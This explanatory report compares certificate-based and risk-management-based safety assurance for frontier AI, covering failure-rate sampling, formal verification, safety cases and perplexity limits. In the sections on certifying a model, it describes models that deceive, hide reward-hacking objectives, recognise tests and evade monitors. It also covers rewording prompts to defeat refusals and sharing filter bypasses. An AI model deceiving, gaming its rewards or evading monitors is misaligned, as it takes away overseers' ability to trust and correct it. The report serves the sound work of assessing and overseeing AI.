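# Compliance-based and risk-management-based safety assurance for frontier AI

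## How do certifying a property and managing risk differ?

Safety assurance means giving people good grounds to believe that a technology is safe enough to use. Engineers and regulators do this in two main ways. In compliance-based assurance, an assessor checks whether the system, or the firm that built it, meets a requirement set in advance. In risk-management-based assurance, assessors work out how much risk remains in a particular case once safeguards are in place, and decide whether it is acceptable. Both approaches have advocates who want them applied to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time.

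Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model that writes software, answers questions about biology and, unless something stops it, will help a user who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. A regulator has published a requirement that a model comply with no more than ten of a fixed set of 10,000 prompts asking for such help. An accredited laboratory runs the prompts, the model complies with six, and the laboratory issues a certificate. The certificate shows that this version of the model met this requirement on this test. It does not show how many people will try to misuse the model, or whether the six answers would have brought an amateur any closer to growing a pathogen. It also provides no information about the model's ability to break into computer networks, because the requirement did not cover it.

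A second team assesses the same model's risk. The team lists the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm and estimates how likely and how bad each would be, allowing for the safeguards (identity checks on users, filters on outputs, staff who watch for misuse). It then compares the remaining risk with a stated limit and concludes that releasing this model, to these users and with these safeguards, is acceptable. This conclusion is much broader than the certificate, but it applies only to those users and safeguards. If the developer opens the model to new users or drops a filter, the team has to reassess the risk. The conclusion also does not establish that the model has any particular property.

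A model can pass a certification test and still pose a serious risk, or fail the test and pose little. Suppose a certified model gave harmful answers to six of 10,000 test prompts, a rate of 0.06%. If real attempts at misuse resemble the test prompts, a thousand attempts a year will yield an expected 0.6 harmful answers, and a million will yield 600, but the certificate is the same in both cases. A model that failed the test badly might pose little risk if its only users were fifty vetted biologists who already knew the material.

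### Risk, certificates and safety cases

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. That probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. So the imagined model's knowledge of pathogens is a hazard regardless of who uses the model, but the level of risk depends heavily on the user.

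Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. An acceptance criterion is the stated level or test used to judge whether residual risk is tolerable. Measurement cannot determine where that level should be. ISO/IEC base it on "the current values of society", cost and technical feasibility, and expect people to revisit it when better protection becomes affordable.

The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A certified property is therefore evidence of safety only if someone has already shown that systems with that property carry no intolerable risk. ISO/IEC allow the committee that drafts a standard to assess the risk from specific, known hazards itself, or to leave the assessment to the manufacturer, who also identifies the hazards. The main difference between the two approaches is that compliance-based assurance relies on an earlier risk judgement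 about a whole class of systems, while risk-management-based assurance makes a new one.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how aviation engineers following a guideline called ARP 4754 analyse how critical each function of an aircraft is and derive the failure probability they can accept. For a function such as flight control, the limit is one in a billion per working hour. That analysis determines the requirements on the aircraft's software, which are set out in a separate standard called DO-178. A software team can then work to the standard without reassessing how bad a crash would be.

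ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the reference for certificates. A body reviews the evidence, decides that it shows the specified requirements are met, and issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration if the developer issues it about its own product, and reserve "certification" for statements by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Regulators often use "certificate" more broadly, for any formal statement by an authorised body that a system or firm meets a requirement. The statement has a scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

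Risk managers have no exact counterpart to a certificate. The closest is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. Unlike a certificate, which records a finding, a safety case sets out reasoning that a reviewer can challenge. Feakins and colleagues say that risk management must underpin the safety case from the start of development through to decommissioning. They criticize much of the work on frontier AI for concentrating on the moment of release, since a system that has not failed in testing may still be unsafe.

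### What counts as an internal property

Compliance-based assurance needs something an assessor can check without waiting for harm. "Internal property" is a convenient name for it, though "internal" is a little misleading because the term covers three different things.

One way to certify a property is to examine the model's internal structure. Levy and Perl cite work that used formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to establish exact safety properties of a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Such proofs are about as strong as evidence gets, but they require full access to the network's architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces). They also become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which rules out frontier models.

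Another is behaviour under a defined test, as with the 10,000 prompts. Levy and Perl propose a more careful version. A public authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of inputs to which that limit applies. A statistical tool then samples randomly altered inputs within that range, without looking inside the model, and computes an upper bound on the true failure rate. The model passes if the bound falls within the limit. A pass is therefore meaningful only relative to the limit and range the authority chose. The method also treats failures as random accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks, so it would leave out the imagined model's chief danger, which is a person trying hard to extract a bad answer.

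Risk management has to account for the severity of a failure as well as its probability, so a limit on failure probability is only part of it. The authority has to weigh severity when it chooses the limit, because the tool uses the limit as a fixed input.

The term also covers the developer's practices, such as how it guards the model's weights, who signs off a release, and how much computation it spends on training. These are attractive because an auditor can check many of them without examining the model. But sound practices are only indirect evidence that a model is safe, since a firm can guard its weights perfectly and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

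### Means and ends, parts and wholes

Scholars of regulation were classifying safety rules before anyone proposed such rules for frontier AI. The standard classification appears in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2018 US report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. It draws on the work of Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. A rule can command means (take this action) or ends (achieve this result). It can also target one contributor to a problem (the micro level) or the problem itself (the macro level). American car safety standards are mostly micro, with separate requirements for lighting, braking and so on. The fuel economy rule is macro, since it requires carmakers to reach an average across their fleet and lets them choose how.

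Crossing the two features gives four designs, which would apply to the imagined model roughly as follows.

| Design | Usual label | Example from other fields | Possible rule for the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Install a particular type of valve | Keep the weights under listed security controls |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level | Comply with at most ten of the 10,000 test prompts |
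| Macro-means | Management-based | Establish and run a safety management programme | Analyse the risks, plan controls and write a safety case |
| Macro-ends | General duty or liability | Avoid a transport accident | Pay for serious harm that the model causes |

The usual labels are ambiguous. Some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", and these rules are also prescriptive in one sense, since they specify how a firm should manage itself.

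Compliance-based assurance fits mostly with the two micro designs, because a requirement that outsiders can fix in advance and check usually applies to one part or one pathway. Risk-management-based assurance is closest to macro-means, where the National Academies place safety-case regulation. The fit is loose because the classification sorts rules by what they command, whereas the two approaches differ in their verdicts. The National Academies point out that a macro-means rule does not oblige a firm to reach any specific level of risk. A firm could analyse its hazards, file its plan, satisfy the inspector and still leave a risk that nobody had judged acceptable. The inspector's finding would then be a compliance verdict on the firm's planning. It would become risk-management-based assurance only if someone compared the residual risk with an acceptance criterion.

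Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum think that general-purpose AI calls for management-based rules. Their *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) compares such a model to a knife, which can dice a tomato or injure a person. The harm depends on the use, so nobody can determine it by examining the knife alone. Their *Leashes, not guardrails* grants that a standard performance test makes sense for an AI-assisted braking system, which has one well-defined job, whereas a regulator would struggle even to list the outputs worth testing in a general-purpose model, which has no single job.

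Coglianese and Crum note that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan for its prevention. This is encouraging but only partly applicable to frontier AI, because regulators can measure toxic emissions every year but have no comparable data for rare AI catastrophes. The National Academies warn that regulators may lack the expertise to review plans specific to each firm. That worry is greater for frontier AI, where regulators can know much less than developers, as Coglianese and Crum acknowledge.

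### Three contrasts that cut across this one

Compliance and risk management can each use precise or general requirements. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places rules and principles at the ends of a spectrum of how precisely a regulator words a requirement. A principle that frontier systems should be safe and secure is near one end, and a rule that developers must evaluate models by a named protocol is near the other. The paper recommends that AI regulation start nearer the principles and become more rule-based over time. Precise wording makes certification easier, but ISO/IEC standards also allow for general requirements, which an inspector applies by professional judgement. A risk-management regime can also depend on a very precise number, such as a maximum yearly probability of a fatal accident.

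Whether assurance is mandatory or voluntary is a separate matter. The National Academies reserve "regulation" for binding commands, and these can require either approach. British nuclear operators must produce safety cases to meet their licence conditions, as *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* explains. By contrast, AI companies have sought certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation.

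The difference between certifying a property and managing risk can also be confused with a difference in timing. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that regulators apply in advance, such as licences, from those that follow a breach, such as fines or liability for harm. A licence can depend on a passed test or on a judgement that residual risk is acceptable. A regulator can also let firms release products without approval and punish them later for breaking a very specific rule. The National Academies accordingly treat approval in advance as a way of enforcing rules and leave it out of the four designs. They include liability as a macro-ends command. Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but it does not involve assessing the model before harm occurs.

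The phrase "risk-based regulation" makes the difference between certifying a property and managing risk harder to see. According to Schuett and colleagues, it can mean requirements proportionate to an activity's risk, or regulation that officials develop with tools such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. The European Union's AI Act is risk-based in the first sense because it sorts AI systems into tiers by their potential for harm and attaches duties to each tier. A law can sort systems this way and still have assessors check only whether a system meets fixed requirements.

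### Mixed cases

Both approaches are ideal types, or simplified models, and real regimes combine them. A firm can, for instance, obtain a certificate for the way it manages risk, in which case the auditor examines the firm's risk management and judges whether it complies with a standard. Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Anda Bologa, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a think tank, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and IBM among the other holders. The certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. Bologa notes that it does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's model Claude. The IAF/ISO communiqué on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, likewise states that the requirements apply to an organisation's management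 system and not to its products.

Risk-management regimes can also include compliance requirements. British nuclear licences set high-level goals, and operators argue in a safety case that they meet them. But where a plant's reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's assessment principles call for compliance with appropriate standards. An operator therefore complies with a software standard, uses that compliance as evidence in its argument about the plant's risk, and complies with its licence by producing that argument. The National Academies found that regulators tend to pair rules that require management systems with narrower rules on particular sources of risk. Coglianese and Crum suggest a similar pairing for chatbots, in which a developer with a general duty to manage risk must also program its model to offer crisis-line details when a user asks for instructions for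 self-harm.

With layers like these, a regime's character depends on which finding ultimately determines whether the model is released. The imagined model's certificate could be enough on its own. Alternatively, the second team could treat it as one piece of evidence, using the measured rate of 0.06% to help estimate how often a malicious user would succeed. The team would then have to ask how closely the 10,000 prompts resemble what such a user would type.

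## How could an AI model be certified as having a required property?

A regulator has to make several decisions before a model can be tested for certification. In the earlier hypothetical example of a model that answers biology questions, the public wants the model not to help an amateur grow a dangerous pathogen, but no laboratory can test that requirement as stated. Someone has to decide which pathogens count, what counts as help, and how much the amateur already knows. The regulator in the example made these decisions by writing 10,000 prompts, and the certificate's value depends on the choice of prompts.

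The next step is to specify the test method and the pass mark. The laboratory needs to know whether to send each prompt once or fifty times, whether to leave the developer's output filters on, and who decides that an answer amounts to compliance. Such details can matter more than the pass mark. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues, who found that minor changes in the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If rewording turned even one refusal in twenty into an answer, the imagined model would comply with about 500 of the 10,000 prompts, far more than the ten that the pass mark allows.

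If the model passes, the certificate states its version and the test conditions, and the certification body then has to watch for changes. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to a web browser, and any of these can alter its behaviour even if the product's name stays the same. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update and every change in the conditions of use. If a developer updates its model often, how often it needs a new certificate depends largely on which updates count as "material".

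### Bounding a failure rate by sampling

In Levy and Perl's certification procedure, δ is the failure probability that the authority will accept, and ε is the range of variation, such as glare or typing errors, to which that limit applies. The authority has to choose δ, because engineers cannot calculate it. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which a society sets knowing that some accidents will happen at speeds below it.

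To make the measurement, a statistical tool called RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies within ε, and records the highest confidence score the network gives any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and applies a mathematical transformation if they do not. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the score would be high enough to cause an error.

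Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network errs when the score passes 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve puts about one score in a billion beyond it. The tool can therefore estimate a tiny probability without drawing billions of samples, but the estimate is sensitive to the fit. If the true standard deviation were 0.06, the threshold would be only five standard deviations above the average, and the failure rate would be about 290 times higher.

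A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats the test on a random set of images from one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one. The sum is the upper bound that the authority compares with δ. A regulator with few specialists could run the test, even if the developer keeps the product's design secret.

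Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognize pedestrians. They borrow δ from aviation, at one failure in a billion operating hours, and divide it like a budget among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. Scratched lenses are less common than sensor noise, so the regulator can tolerate a higher failure probability when a lens is scratched. The weights are estimates of exposure, so a certificate built this way includes some risk assessment and will mislead if drivers meet more glare than the regulator assumed. Levy and Perl demonstrate only the procedure. They report no measured failure rate for any braking system, and they list a trial on a real one as a priority for future work.

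The reported measurements come from much smaller systems. The Exact Count algorithm finds a network's true failure rate by dividing the possible inputs into ever smaller regions until it can classify each one. On networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates fell within 1% of the exact figures and took less than 16 minutes, while Exact Count took hours. On slightly larger networks, Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours. This is a good result for speed, but I would not rely on it for a failure-rate limit of one in a billion.

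If the 1% means one percentage point, as the figures in their comparison on language models suggest, the error could be ten million times the limit. Shrinking Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion would take more than a billion billion images. The procedure also starts only with images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count a pedestrian the network misses in an unaltered photograph.

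The method is even harder to apply to language models. When testers swapped random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the check for normality even after transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the true values found by exhaustive testing (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%), but its formal guarantee doesn't hold unless the scores are normally distributed. Levy and Perl suggest either counting every case, which is rarely feasible, or redefining the domain so that the scores are normally distributed, for example by substituting words of similar meaning instead of characters. The second option changes the domain to suit the method and leaves typing errors uncertified, though users will still make them. Levy and Perl do ask for anything left uncertified to be flagged on the certificate.

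RoMA does not cover deliberate attacks because an attacker does not sample inputs at random. If one phrasing in a billion draws out a dangerous answer, the average failure rate is very low, but an attacker needs only to find that phrasing and share it. RoMA also uses confidence scores over a fixed list of labels. A chatbot writing prose has no such list, so a certifier would need a second system to label its answers harmful or harmless, and that system would make its own errors.

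### Proving a property

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a version made of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. The networks take inputs such as the distance, speed and heading of another aircraft, and choose among five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues proved, for nearly all the networks, that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a specified range of distances and speeds. They also found inputs that violated some other properties.

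Each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. A network is therefore a set of linear equations with a two-way switch at every neuron, and the solver searches for a setting of the switches that would violate the property. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ settings, or about 10⁹⁰. The solver can rule out most of them in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method prevents the running time from growing explosively with network size in the worst case. Such proofs are therefore limited to networks of a few thousand neurons.

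Faster solvers would not help with the harder problem of defining the property mathematically. An engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a set of inequalities on the network's inputs, but nobody knows how to write "helps an amateur grow a pathogen" that way.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could check each plan or program that a frontier network produces instead of analysing the whole network. But in the pathogen case, the world model would have to cover laboratory biology and the behaviour of whoever reads the answer, and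 any mistake in it would carry over into the guarantee. Progress in automated proof makes the verifier more plausible but helps much less with the world model and the safety specification.

### Looking inside the model

Some of the properties that people most want certified are facts about a model's internal workings, such as the absence of deception. Behavioural tests are weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, because a deceptive model might recognize the test and behave well. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity, which could in principle avoid this problem.

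In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of a Llama model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still judged it inadequate as a robust defence. If one response in 100,000 is deceptive, a certifier using the probe at that setting would get about a thousand false alarms for each true one. The researchers also measured its accuracy on deception that they had set up or could identify themselves, so the figures may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive in some other way.

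An experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to a real inspection. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth had no access to the weights or the data, and failed. So inspectors with good access can find a hidden objective. But to certify that a model has none, a certifier would have to rely on an inspection that found nothing, and would need to know how often such inspections miss something. An experiment with four teams and one model is too small to establish that rate.

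Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a similar conclusion in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current methods explain only part of what a network does, and the unexplained part could contain the deception. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

Developers also inspect a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is easier to read than internal activity, but it may become less useful over time. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models built on better text predictors can do more work without writing their reasoning down. For now, an inspector could honestly certify that a named set of tools found no sign of deception in a particular model, which is a much weaker claim than that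 the model does not deceive.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a property that is far easier to measure. In pretraining, developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published figures come from code it had held out of training.

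*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, makes the technical case for common limits on training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most of the methods used to build modern AI as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

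Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want safeguards to be shown to be adequate before each step past a capability limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal therefore has a property to certify and a way to measure it, but no pass mark or certifier.

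Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks.

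| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Certifying that a model is not too capable requires an upper bound.

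The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond. They could get under the limit while giving up almost nothing, by making the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

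In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the result carried over to the leading labs, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a limit had pushed developers to concentrate on everything except pretraining.

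Loss per token is also hard to compare between labs because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, a model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that uses 1,300 tokens has an average of 0.69, inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and OpenAI staff said that an adjustment is easy. The labs would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

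Perplexity could still be useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called it a natural metric to set limits around. It also reflects efficiency gains that a limit on training compute would miss. The evidence draganover collected suggests that perplexity is better suited to judging whether models can still be monitored than to capping their capability. If better prediction lets models do more without visible reasoning, a perplexity limit would mark roughly where monitoring that reasoning starts to fail. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

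Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors in the labs to verify the numbers. These measures are closer to what people fear, but it is harder to agree on a pass mark for any of them.

### Approval before release

Supporters of approval regulation would require developers to obtain certification before they can proceed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as government licensing that depends at least partly on required experiments. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approval gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and another before deployment. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,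 has proposed principles for legislation that include risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators with employee-like access.

One argument for approval is that some harms cannot be undone, so a fine or a recall would come too late. Another is that developers judge their own products poorly when rivals are close behind. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic argument for independent certification, whether mandatory or voluntary. Buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones discount the claims of both, so careful developers get no return on their safety spending. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices would do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve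 this problem, because it disadvantages firms that publish their models' weaknesses, which competitors and plaintiffs can then use against them.

Critics answer that the science cannot yet support a certificate. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval would suit frontier AI if a government applied it simplistically, because regulators would struggle to define the product and be deeply uncertain about the harms. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede much of this. Evaluators mostly test the model apart from the system around it, capable models can detect tests, few people monitor what happens after release, and existing standards cover only parts of the process. A premature certificate could do harm by reassuring buyers and officials. Levy and Perl suggest that a certified failure rate might become a legal benchmark, in which case a weak certificate could also help a negligent developer in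 court.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that waiting has a downside. Regulation of social media arrived after much of the damage was done, and they expect the same with AI unless someone outside the firms can give a credible signal earlier. Their remedy is hard to reconcile with this, since they want certificates based on real-world outcomes, which nobody can observe until people are using the system. That may suit a hiring tool or a tutoring program, but not a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

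Levy and Perl have a better reply, at least for narrow properties. If a certificate's limit and test method are public, anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and, if the certificate is wrong, show that it is, which they can't do with paperwork about a firm's procedures. A regulator could start with properties that laboratories can measure and add others as methods improve, much as Carpenter and Ezell hope that governments will learn from lighter forms of AI regulation.

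For the properties that matter most in frontier AI, such as the absence of deception, the dispute depends on what a regulator does when the evidence is inadequate. The regulator could refuse approval, leaving developers to pay for the missing science if they want a licence. Approval regulation would then act as a moratorium of unknown length on the most capable models, which some of its supporters would welcome but most developers would not. Critics who fear false reassurance assume instead that the regulator would approve models based on poor tests.

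## How is residual risk judged acceptable?

Certifiers can stop once they have a test result, but risk assessors also have to make a decision about a particular release. They work through a cycle: find the hazards, estimate the risk of each, add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, compare it with an acceptance criterion, decide, and keep monitoring after release. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, sets out much the same steps.

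### From hazards to a decision

The team first describes the system and its users, then lists what could go wrong. For frontier AI, people disagree even about what belongs on the list. Feakins and colleagues observe that much of the AI work covers only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when its damage reaches such a figure, and who decides. Nobody will estimate the risk of a hazard that is missing from the list, so the choice of what to include can matter more than any later calculation.

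Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they can't, they try to make harm from it less likely or less severe. A developer could remove material on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data, but Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this completely, given how much data there is. In their example, the developer then trains the model on human feedback to decline harmful requests, and adds further safeguards because this training is imperfect.

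Safeguards can create new risks. For example, training on human feedback can make a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its user. The risk owner, the person or firm responsible for the system, has to accept that risk or spend more to reduce it. Engineers record each hazard and what they did about it in a hazard log.

An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use the imagined biology model to build a weapon. Safeguards stop 95% of these attempts, and 2% of the other 50 succeed:

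1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 success a year

If the safeguards actually stop only 80% of attempts, 200 get through and four succeed. The drop from 95% to 80% quadruples the residual risk, because the share of attempts that get through rises from 5% to 20%.

The other numbers are just as uncertain. Nobody can count the attempts that go unnoticed, and the 2% depends on how much a model's answer helps someone in a laboratory. Failures also come in clusters, because someone who finds a way around a filter can post it online. A filter that stopped 95% of attempts last month may then stop far fewer this month.

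A safeguard may also not be running at all. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters were off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to want a weapon, so the added risk could have been small. But anyone who applied the filters' measured success rate to all of the company's traffic would have overestimated the protection they provided.

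If the limit in the invented example were two successes a year, the team would accept an estimate of one and reject an estimate of four. The team would then test the estimate through monitoring. If successes occur at random, the chance of a year without any is 37% when the true rate is one a year, and 2% when it is four. A year with no observed successes would therefore be fairly good evidence for the lower rate, provided that someone would have noticed a success.

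This works much less well for rare events. The chance of a year without a success is 99% if the rate is one per century and 96% if it is four, so such a year does little to show which rate is right.

### Setting the limit

An acceptance criterion can be a numerical limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit under which the risk is unacceptable if a frontier model has a one in ten million chance or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If each success in the invented example killed 1,000 people, one success a year would be ten million times the limit. To meet the limit by improving safeguards alone, the developer would have to block all but about one in 200 million attempts. Nobody can measure a filter that precisely, so the developer would need some other reason to expect attempts to fail, such as the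 model's lack of knowledge about the subject.

A numerical limit at least shows how much risk a society has decided to tolerate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that workers should bear, and one in 10,000 as the most for members of the public living near an industrial hazard. It generally regards risks below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

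Under ALARP, the risk owner can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the invented example, an identity check that halved the number of successful attempts for a few million pounds would surely be required. Having a team read every conversation by hand to catch a tiny fraction of the remaining attempts might not be required. The test suits a new technology because it becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper, without a regulator having to revise a numerical limit. But applying it requires knowing which safeguards are practicable, and frontier AI has few established standards to draw on.

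Feakins and colleagues also apply ALARP to extreme harms. If a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity seems infinite, and no release could be acceptable. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a risk owner weigh further risk reductions against their cost. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the assessor still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe before using ALARP to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

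Another approach is to require that a new system make things no worse. French railway engineers have long required a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. For AI, the usual comparison is with models that people can already use. If a free model already answers a question about pathogens equally well, a new model that answers it adds little risk.

This criterion can permit a lot of risk. If existing models lead to four successful attacks a year, a new model that only draws attackers away from them will pass. Each new model also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If developers treat an increase of up to 10% as insignificant, five releases could raise the total risk by 61%.

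Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets conditions on such arguments, which the company calls marginal risk analysis. Anthropic commits to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other developers' models pose similar ones. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer can approve it. These conditions make the reasoning more visible but do not set a maximum for total risk.

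### What goes into a safety case

Comparing a risk estimate with a limit is only as convincing as the reasoning behind the estimate. Buhl and colleagues explain that in industries such as energy and transport, assurance traditionally meant following rules for a product's design. After accidents in the 1960s to 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave developers too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases emerged as an alternative. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, and the reviewer assumes it is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

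A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and a context. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model with a trillion parameters. The context is that anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and software tools, and for some further training. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

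The claim is that the model's risk is below the limit of one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because its capabilities fall short of the red lines. The evidence includes test results, a consultation with experts on where to set the red lines, a report from outsiders who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of later improvements.

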